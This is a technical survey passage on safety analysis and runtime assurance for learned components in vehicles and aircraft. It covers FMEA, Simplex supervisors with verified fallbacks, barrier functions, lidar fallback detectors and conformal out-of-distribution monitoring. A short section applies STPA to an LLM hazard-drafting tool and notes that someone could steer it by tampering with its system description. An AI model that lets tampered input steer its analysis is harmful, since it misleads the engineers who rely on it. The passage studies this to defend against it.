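The team scores each failure for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. It multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number* and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. On the usual scale of 1 to 10, a labelling error scored 9, 4 and 7 would get 252. The number helps a team order its work but is a poor measure of the size of a risk. A failure scored 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does one scored 3, 4 and 5, although the first may kill someone and the second may be a nuisance.

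The usual scoring criteria also proved ambiguous for machine learning, so *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduced tailored ones. It also added a step for constructing labels and an initial step for analysing the hazards of the whole system. The hazard analysis is the more important addition, because a team that hasn't identified half-hidden pedestrians as a danger has no particular reason to collect images of them.

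*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* extends its table beyond the network to problems with tools and people, including software timeouts, unclear escalation paths and staff who rely too much on automation.

The 2025 paper left demonstrating the method's benefits to future work. The 2026 paper illustrates the new steps with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, but comparing the miss rates of networks built with and without the method would provide stronger evidence. Even a perfect training process can produce a network that fails to detect the man bent over his pushchair.

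### Language models as analysts

These analyses take a lot of work. Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues at IBM report in *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* that FMEAs with more than 1,500 failure modes are not uncommon, and that creating them costs millions of dollars in labour. The researchers had language models list the parts of industrial equipment that can fail, then compared the lists with those in FMEAs written by experts.

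Without examples, the best model found 18% of the experts' components. With 15 examples from similar equipment, it found about 60%. Combining five sets of answers and keeping every component raised this to 67%, but fewer than half of the listed components were correct. Keeping only the components that appeared in all five sets raised the share that were correct to 91%, but the list then included only 31% of the experts' components. The models were Llama 3, Flan-UL2 and Mixtral, which are several generations old, so current models may do considerably better.

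The system still saved time. An engineer with decades of experience used it to produce 100 FMEAs and needed about four hours for each, including corrections, compared with several person-days by the traditional method.

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, used language models to analyse automotive systems, starting from diagrams. The models extracted signals and categorised components with 92% accuracy, and scored severity, occurrence and detectability with 70% to 90% accuracy. However, they could not reliably propose new ways to detect a failure, which is a serious weakness for runtime supervision because its designers need them.

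*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that human reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions drafted by the LLM to be correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. They judged 49 of 50 drafted causal scenarios correct and useful. The example was an aircraft braking system from the 2018 STPA handbook, so the model may have seen a worked solution in training. These counts also exclude any unsafe control actions that the model failed to list.

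Fault trees generated by language models have improved quickly from a low starting point. In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni, 2024), ChatGPT's first fault tree for a laser scanner was an unreadable picture. For *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 126 fault trees, experts wrote three example trees, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest, and experts then reviewed every draft. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026), from Fraunhofer, proposes a more limited role for the model, which suggests causes while a human analyst leads the analysis.

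The drafting tool can introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, for example, that it could email a report while validation errors remain unresolved, and that someone could influence the analysis by tampering with the system description.

Language models thus reduce the work of writing down what experts already know about familiar equipment. None of these figures measures whether the models find hazards that experts overlook, which is the harder problem with learned components.

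### What the road-vehicle standards require

Two standards already require carmakers to do much of this analysis. One is ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* illustrates it with a car that allows hands-off driving on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road next to a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

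ISO 26262 grades hazards by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). Here the hazard is graded too low to receive an integrity level, but it would receive level A or B if the situation were more common. ISO 21448 still requires the developers to assess the remaining risk, because the error could injure someone and the driver may not be able to prevent the injury.

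They compare this risk with an *acceptance criterion*, such as the car being no more dangerous than a competent human driver. They then break the criterion down into *validation targets*, which are measurable test goals for each class of scenario. As Schmitt and colleagues point out, an annex to ISO 21448 also describes an analysis of the training process, but the standard doesn't prescribe a specific technique for it.

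ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI system and link each one to requirements for the data. They must analyse the system for errors (FMEA, fault trees and STPA are all suitable) and verify it both alone and inside the larger system. After release, they must monitor it and be ready to respond to unacceptable risks. They need a new approval before putting a modified system back into operation. A network that keeps learning on the road fits poorly with this process, and Nolte and colleagues treat such learning as a separate category of problem.

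*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* also derives monitoring rules for the hands-off example. At least five times a second, the software computes its confidence that the car is inside its operational design domain. If confidence falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down. If the estimated position drifts more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must slow to 10 km/h or less, although driving that slowly on a motorway is also hazardous.

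The numbers are a proof of concept, and some don't match. One requirement calls for at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications per second, the software makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. That conversion does not yet exist for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

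Developers can correct some wrong assumptions by monitoring the system in operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes logging every violation a monitor detects and using the log to improve the network or its safety specification. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), developers may also have to adjust the safety requirements if the AI system can't meet them in operation. For the pedestrian detector, that could mean restricting the car to daylight.

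### Situations that nobody has listed

Critics object that analysts can't list unknown situations in advance, however good their method is. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, note that FMEA becomes speculative for new technology with no failure history. STPA's guidewords help analysts search for scenarios but don't supply specific ones, such as a half-hidden pedestrian, and McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that a team must still judge whether it has identified enough scenarios. Diemert and Weber, who extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour, accept that designers can't always define the possible changes in advance or show that they are safe. In those cases, the system has to assess each change during operation.

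Defenders of design-time analysis can reply that supervisors depend on it too, because someone has to decide what a supervisor should monitor. Gautham and colleagues observe that most research on runtime monitoring focuses on how to monitor and assumes that a safety analysis has already supplied the conditions to monitor. Fenn and colleagues similarly point out that, in aircraft, checking that a network's output lies within a plausible range may not show that it is safe in its context. If a network performs poorly in part of its operating domain, the monitor has to reject its output there, and designers can build in that check only if they have found the weak area.

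The reply is right, but a supervisor's designers only have to identify the dangerous states, which are far fewer than the scenes that could lead to them. For example, a monitor that checks whether the car can still stop works for a pedestrian, a fallen tree or an object nobody has imagined, as long as its sensor picks up the obstacle.

Runtime monitors can overlook a dangerous state. McDermid and colleagues include giving way to emergency services in their safe operating concept, and cite a 2023 crash of a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco as a sign that autonomous vehicles do not always give way. A monitor that measures only the distance to objects ahead would not raise an alarm when a fire engine approached from the side.

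## The case for a simple supervisor with a verified fallback

Once engineers know which states are dangerous, they can try to keep the machine out of them without first proving that the learned component works. They add a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and a supervisor that hands control to it before the machine reaches one of those states. Engineers call this design *runtime assurance*. Most versions descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Simplex was originally unrelated to machine learning, and *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running.

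Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct, but can't verify a faster and more complicated one. They run the fast program first and allow it only to rearrange the list, so it can't add, delete or change an item. A verified check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is always correct, and the wait is never longer than the time limit plus the time bubble sort needs. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on Simplex, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other.

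A car can't check its commands this way, because there is no quick test of whether a steering command is correct. Sha's supervisor uses a weaker test. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe after the car carried out the command. If the controller might not be able to, the supervisor rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command without establishing that it is correct.

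### Why switching in time is enough

In Simplex, an *untrusted controller* does the machine's normal work. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person, such as a patient who presses a button for more morphine. The *trusted controller* is the fallback, which does only what safety requires, for example braking to a halt. *Decision logic* chooses between them many times a second. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the decision logic, and make sure faults in the untrusted controller can't corrupt or delay either.

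Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. When the normal controller is in control, the aircraft should stay in states from which the secondary controller could keep it stable. Boeing trusted the secondary controller because of more than 25 years of service, so a trusted controller is not always one that has been mathematically proved correct.

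A state can be harmless now and still be hopeless. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it will. The decision logic therefore needs the *recoverable set* R, which contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system out of harm from then on. R satisfies an *invariance condition*. If x(t) is the state at time t and the fallback takes over at time t₀, then

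x(t₀) ∈ R implies x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ t₀.

The condition holds because a recovery that succeeds from its starting point also succeeds from any later point along the way. If the car can stop safely from its current state, it can still stop safely one second into the stop.

At each check, the decision logic predicts where the untrusted controller's command would take the system by the next check. If that state is in R, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

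Safety can be proved by induction. Suppose the system is in R at some check. If the decision logic lets the command through, it has established that the system will be in R at the next check. If the fallback takes over, the system stays in R because of the invariance condition. So a system that starts in R is in R at every check. R contains no harmful states, so no harm occurs. If the decision logic waited until the system had left R, the fallback might be too late to prevent harm.

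The argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands. This makes it attractive for learned components, because developers can retrain a network without repeating the proof. But the prediction must also cover the time between checks, and it must match the real machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the machine deviates significantly from the model.

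### A car approaching an obstacle

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², but the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage. The car therefore needs

15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 metres

to stop. At this speed, R contains every distance of 23.25 metres or more.

The supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. If the supervisor let the car continue when the distance was 24 metres, the next check would come at 22.5 metres, which is too late. It therefore has to act as soon as the distance falls below 23.25 + 1.5 = 24.75 metres.

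This assumes the car holds its speed. If the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car will be closer and moving faster at the next check, so the threshold rises to about 25.3 metres. The decision logic must therefore use the command as well as the current state.

The state must also include whether the brakes have engaged. A car 18.75 metres from the obstacle at 15 m/s can stop in time if its brakes are already working, but not if they take another 0.3 seconds to engage. A supervisor that started braking and then returned control too early would lose its guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* supervisors, which keep control until the system meets a separate release condition.

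The recoverable set R depends on a worst-case assumption about braking. If the road might allow a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the threshold rises from 24.75 to 43.5 metres. If the road provides less braking than the designers assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that physical failures can have a similar effect, changing how a system responds so that the original design no longer works. The advantage over an ordinary worst-case design is that the pessimistic value affects the car only near the boundary of R. Everywhere else, the learned component can drive without restriction.

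The US Air Force's F-16 shows that the design can work outside a laboratory. The untrusted controller is the pilot, and the supervisor is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency recovery and starts the recovery if that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain. The fallback is always to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. In May 2016, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

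### Filtering each command and predicting where it leads

A car that drives normally until 24.75 metres and then brakes as hard as it can is unpleasant to ride in. A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual. The designers describe the recoverable set by a function h of the state that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. A filter then accepts a command only if

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

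where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system can't cross. If a command violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

For the braking car, leave out the 0.3-second delay and let h = d − v²/12, the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. With α(h) = h, the condition limits the acceleration u to

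u ≤ 6(h/v − 1).

If the car is doing 15 m/s at 33.75 metres, it may no longer accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 26.25 metres and at the full 6 m/s² at 18.75 metres. With α(h) = 2h, the filter would let the car hold its speed until 26.25 metres, but the car would then have to brake more abruptly.

Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. The car must always be able to satisfy the condition with the brakes it has, and the command must affect dh/dt directly. Distance to the obstacle alone doesn't qualify, because a braking command changes the car's speed at once but its distance only later. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough set the main challenge of the method. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) nevertheless applies the method to a fighter jet, the VISTA F-16.

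A *reachability check* computes where the system could go next when some quantities are known only within a range. Suppose the car's true speed is between 14.5 and 15.5 m/s and its brakes provide between 5 and 7 m/s². Stopping then takes between 19.4 and 28.7 metres. The supervisor may let the car continue only if the longest of these stops, begun 0.1 seconds later, would still end short of the obstacle. It therefore has to act about 30.2 metres from the obstacle instead of 24.75. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Musau, 2022) combines such checks with Simplex, so that engineers can examine how a controller's decisions affect future states without analysing the controller itself.

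With these predictions, designers of complicated machines don't need a formula for R. The supervisor simulates the recovery at each check and keeps the latest plan that ended safely. Even the fallback can then be a neural network, because if it fails to find a new safe plan, the machine follows the last one that passed. This method requires more computation during operation, and long predictions are more sensitive to errors in the measurements and the model.

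### Obstacles that the network misses

All these methods use the distance to the obstacle. In the pedestrian example, the car doesn't have that distance because the network didn't report anyone. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the same division of work to perception. The learned software drives the car, while a second detector, with no learned parts, looks for obstacles in the data from a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser beams. If the detector finds an obstacle that the network hasn't reported, and the car might not be able to stop before hitting it, the supervisor applies the brakes.

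Bansal and colleagues chose to focus on missed obstacles after reviewing four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the car's software failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, the 2018 crash in Tempe, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and eventually ignored her. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

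The second detector can be simple because it doesn't have to classify obstacles. A lidar alone can't support normal driving, but emergency braking only requires detecting that something solid is in the way.

The detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, works with beams stacked one above another. On a flat road, neighbouring beams land at points on a level line. The algorithm calculates the angle of the line from each point to the next, and marks an obstacle where the angle changes by more than a threshold of 10 degrees. Unlike the pedestrian network, it can be proven to detect any upright obstacle on a flat road that two neighbouring beams land on. The angle has to go from 0 degrees on the road to 90 degrees on the obstacle in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more.

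The beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle that is far away may fit between them. The algorithm is therefore certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x only if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With k = 0.03 and b = 0.1 metres (values chosen for illustration), an obstacle 20 metres away must be at least 0.7 metres tall.

This *detectability bound* leads to a speed limit. If the car is certain to detect obstacles in time to have D metres for stopping, brakes at a and needs at most L seconds to react, its highest safe speed is

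v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, representing the back of a saloon car. These values gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That corresponds to a D of about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. The car in the braking example would be too fast for this sensor because it must act at 24.75 metres. The reaction time looks optimistic, since the measured worst cases for the supervisor's software add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

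The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, recorded on real roads. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possibly missed. After inspecting these by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces, and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. That is a good result, but the count includes the same vehicles across multiple frames, so it provides much less evidence than 7,565 separate encounters would.

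The supervised car also did well in simulation, with starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead. In about 800 runs, the network missed the vehicle and the supervisor had to respond. Bansal and colleagues compared these with about 800 runs of an ideal car that braked from the first moment. The outcomes were the same at speeds below 17.71 m/s, but the supervised car crashed more often above that speed.

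The supervisor protects only against missed obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and the network doesn't report it, the supervisor brakes. Once the network reports the deer, the supervisor releases the brakes, even if the planner then chooses a path that hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and their supervisor can't compare the two. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover bad planning decisions about a pedestrian the network has detected.

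### Taxiing aircraft and commercial cars

A project led by Collins Aerospace and funded by the US defence research agency DARPA built a similar supervisor for an aircraft moving on the ground. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steers accordingly. Cofer describes monitors that make the same estimate by other means. One adds up velocity readings from satellite navigation, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third adds up acceleration measurements. The supervisor uses whichever monitor's estimate is most certain at the time to predict where the aircraft would come to rest, then orders normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. Another monitor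 checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps the aircraft return to normal speed.

The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and chooses the response, with a proof that the software is correct. To test the whole design, they deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Collins reports that the supervisor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The developer ran these demonstrations itself and gives no figures for how often the supervisor intervened, failed to intervene or stopped the aircraft unnecessarily. The demonstrations do show the supervisor handling a kind of network error that its designers had not programmed into the monitors. Cofer also asks whether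 engineers can build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component, a question that applies to every such design.

Carmakers are buying similar combinations. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a system that pairs a learned driving model, Alpamayo, with "independent safety checks". NVIDIA also says that its DRIVE AV software, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, combines classical perception with end-to-end models (networks that turn sensor data into a driving plan). NVIDIA gives no test results or proof for these claims. It also doesn't describe the checks, the fallback or the conditions for switching, so outsiders can't tell whether the Simplex guarantee applies.

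*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for machines that use large general-purpose models. It puts a Simplex layer under the whole system, with a verified controller ready to take over. In this design, the large models help interpret scenes and prepare plans but never control the machine directly.

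### The objection that such supervisors are too cautious

A supervisor can make a machine safe by restricting it so much that it becomes useless. Perception Simplex can respond to a missed obstacle only with an emergency stop, and it can't tell a car parked beside the lane from one parked in it. Its developers acknowledge that it can seriously reduce performance even when the network is working properly.

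They reply that the supervisor intervenes only when the network has missed something the car might hit, and that designers can raise the speed limit by fitting a better lidar. The second reply is stronger because the formula shows exactly how much each extra metre of detection range raises the limit.

The F-16's designers treated unnecessary interventions as a safety problem. Their requirements, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots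 turn it off, leaving them with no protection.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, go further and let the supervisor and the learned component exchange information. In ordinary Simplex, the supervisor simply overrides a dangerous command. Here it gives the planner another chance:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The supervisor checks the action against its safety constraints and accepts it if it passes.
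3. If the action fails, the supervisor sends the constraints to the planner, for example the position of the missed obstacle, and asks for a new action.
4. The supervisor checks the new action and accepts it if it passes.
5. If the new action also fails, the fallback takes over.

The theorem is that this procedure always ends in a safe action. It holds if the check never passes an unsafe action, the system starts in a recoverable state and the fallback keeps it in one, and the supervisor is operating in the conditions for which its designers verified it. The proof then only has to cover the three possible outcomes. In the first two, the action has passed the check, and in the third, the fallback is safe by assumption.

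The supervisor also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are to decide how to respond to a missed obstacle. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is farther away. Safety standards normally forbid a supervisor to rely on an unverified component. Bansal and colleagues prove that a missed obstacle still can't cause a failure as long as the lane estimate is correct and obstacle detection and lane detection don't feed into each other. They also prove that the supervisor must not use anything that feeds into the network's obstacle detection, because one error could then affect both.

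They tested the second link in a driving simulator, with an obstacle that the learned driver had missed. Each system drove ten times with the obstacle in its lane and ten times with it close beside the lane.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane | Average time of completed routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
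| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Neither supervised car completed the route with the obstacle in the lane, because a run ended when the car stopped. The learned driver in this simulator couldn't accept constraints, so the researchers tested the planner's second chance in another simulator. There the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes early enough, so the benefit depends on the planner. Nobody has yet tested both links together. The first simulator also had clear daylight, good roads and no other traffic.

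The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, but the supervisor now depends on the lane estimate. If the network misses a stopped car in the lane ahead and the lane estimate wrongly places that car in the next lane, Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger and was never covered by the guarantee, much as no supervisor can help if the brakes fail.

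Bansal and colleagues' formulas show how much risk this trade can add. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the planner fail, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle makes it fail, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the supervisor. If a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together, the probability of failure is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, that is 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with Synergistic Simplex. They call the extra risk marginal, which is true only if f₃ is small or the two errors rarely coincide. They also call lane detection "independent" of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same sensor data, so glare or darkness could affect them together.

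### What the proofs assume about sensing

The Simplex proof assumes that the supervisor knows the state of the system. This is reasonable for the F-16, because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a digital map of it. A car has to measure the distance to each obstacle, and overestimating it reduces the safety margin. In its test on real scenes, Perception Simplex allowed the detector to overestimate a distance by up to 10 centimetres plus 5%. To allow for that error, the supervisor in the braking example would have to act when the measured distance fell below 26.1 metres instead of 24.75.

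The detectability bound also has conditions. At least one beam must land on the road in front of the obstacle, and the obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar in the Waymo data. These conditions are mild, but a third is harder to meet: every beam that hits a solid surface must return a signal. Rain, smoke, dust and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can all prevent that. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For the simulated car, haze would reduce the range from 100 metres to 10 and the safe speed from 64 km/h to about 44, while dense fog would reduce them to 1 metre and about 13 km/h. The car must therefore also measure visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods. Their proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the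 road, but not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise, where the software could still lose an obstacle.

Synergistic Simplex inherits these conditions and also assumes that no sensor fails. In both designs, the guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues argue that this includes motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It doesn't include a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, because the pedestrian is moving across the car's path and a parked car blocks the laser beams until the last moment. The lidar detector may well find the pedestrian in time and apply the brakes before the network reports anyone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

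## The case for monitoring the learned component's inputs and confidence

Suppose the pedestrian pauses between the parked cars, and the perception network reports a lamp post there. A lidar detector like the one in Perception Simplex also detects an obstacle there, but the supervisor doesn't brake because the network has already reported one. The planner treats lamp posts as stationary, so the car drives past at 50 km/h. It stays within every limit on speed, distance and braking until the pedestrian steps forward.

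Ferreira and colleagues point out that conventional safety monitors check a machine's decisions but often assume its information about the surroundings is correct. Because only a trained network can recognise a pedestrian, they conclude that engineers should monitor the network itself as well as use the physical checks.

### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can observe the network's inputs, its internal activations (the values its neurons compute), its outputs, or whether those outputs are consistent over time and with other sensors.

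| What the monitor observes | What could reveal a problem with the pedestrian detector | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | A second network, trained to compress and rebuild ordinary street images, rebuilds this one badly | The second network may accept images that the detector gets wrong |
| Internal activations | The image activates a combination of neurons that no training image activated | Engineers have no reliable rule for choosing which layer to watch |
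| Outputs | The confidence score is low, or the answer changes when software slightly compresses the image | Networks can be wrong with high confidence |
| Consistency | A pedestrian appears and disappears in successive frames, or two cameras disagree | An error that persists in every frame looks consistent |

A safety team can add any of these monitors to a finished network. Developers can also train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. One popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image, ignoring a random selection of neurons each time. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. The repeated runs take time, and Ferreira and colleagues find that methods of this kind are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety.

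The confidence score that a network already produces is cheaper but easy to misread. A classifier computes a raw score for each category and usually converts the scores with a formula called *softmax*, so that they add up to 1. If the raw scores are 5 for "lamp post", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", the confidence in "lamp post" is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.98.

A confidence of 98% is the network's raw scores converted to another scale. It doesn't mean that 98 out of 100 such answers are right. If a network had only three categories, none of them for dogs, it would still have to divide the full 100% among them when a dog ran into the road.

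Many monitors check whether an input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. This is different from checking whether the output is wrong. A detector trained on summer images may recognise most people in winter coats but miss someone in an ordinary summer scene. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch.

### Conformal anomaly detection

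Conformal anomaly detection turns a *nonconformity score*, a number that is higher for stranger images, into a probability statement. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes two ways to compute the score. One uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The other, deep SVDD, trains a network to map ordinary images close to a central point, and the score is the squared distance from that point.

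The engineers then compute the scores of *n* calibration images, which they kept out of the training. When a new image arrives, the monitor counts how many calibration scores are at least as large as the new one. If that number is *k*, then

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

If 4 of the 999 calibration images have scores at least as large as the new image's, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a threshold the designers chose.

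The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of being among the five highest is 5 in 1,000, so p is 0.005 or less for at most 0.5% of such images. Any way of scoring images gives the promised rate of false alarms, but a poor one detects fewer strange images.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't set a minimum for how many strange images the monitor detects, or cover the pedestrian detector's answers. An image of a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street may well get a normal score even if the detector misses the pedestrian.

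Koutsoukos tested a monitor on airport images from Boeing. The training images contained aircraft and ground vehicles, and people served as the unknown category in the test, which used 3,249 images of known categories and 1,135 images of people. The monitor reached an area under the curve of about 0.85, which means it would rate a random image of a person as more unusual than a random image of a known category about 85% of the time. That is much better than chance, but many images of people were still rated no more unusual than images of ground vehicles.

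### Why video frames strain the guarantee

One unusual frame is weak evidence, so Koutsoukos combines the p-values of several. The calculation resembles a series of bets. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it, for each p-value, by

εp^(ε−1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.5/√p, which is 0.71 for p = 0.5 and 7.07 for p = 0.005. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, as in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a running total a *martingale*. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 100 is at most 1 in 100, so a large total is strong evidence that something has changed. Ten p-values of 0.5 reduce the total to 0.03, while ten of 0.005 raise it to about 312 million. The full method averages the total over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one.

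Video frames are not independent. If a car follows a lorry with a strange painting on its doors for two seconds, a camera taking 20 frames per second records almost the same image 40 times. The calculation counts these as 40 separate unusual events, although the car has met only one strange lorry. The frames are not exchangeable either, because each one resembles its neighbours and so their order matters. Koutsoukos acknowledges that the martingale of a video keeps growing even when the images resemble the training data.

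*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) restricts the calculation to a short sliding window and assumes that the frames inside it are exchangeable. This assumption is plausible only if the camera captures frames much faster than the scene changes, so that consecutive frames differ mainly by random noise. The autoencoder version instead generates several slightly different reconstructions of a single image and computes a p-value for each.

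Neither solution fully restores the guarantee. The frames in a short window may be exchangeable with one another, but their p-values are calculated against calibration images from other scenes. If the lorry is a 1-in-200 sight, all ten frames in the window can have p-values near 0.005, and the total reaches hundreds of millions on a harmless road. The same can happen with ten reconstructions of one frame. Designers therefore have to set the alarm threshold from test drives, which give a measured false-alarm rate but no mathematical bound on it.

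The barrier functions used by some supervisors can themselves be learned, for example by training a network in simulation. Their safety guarantee may fail if the real machine meets disturbances that the simulation left out. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for this problem. It similarly accumulates evidence over time, in this case that the function's value is changing in a way that violates the guarantee's conditions. The probability of a false alarm is bounded no matter when the monitor stops within a mission, and the bound holds for a finite amount of data. For a drone in a warehouse whose layout changes, the monitor can show that the safety guarantee no longer applies. As with conformal detection, a bound on false alarms doesn't establish how quickly the monitor will detect a real problem.

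### Uncertainty wrappers

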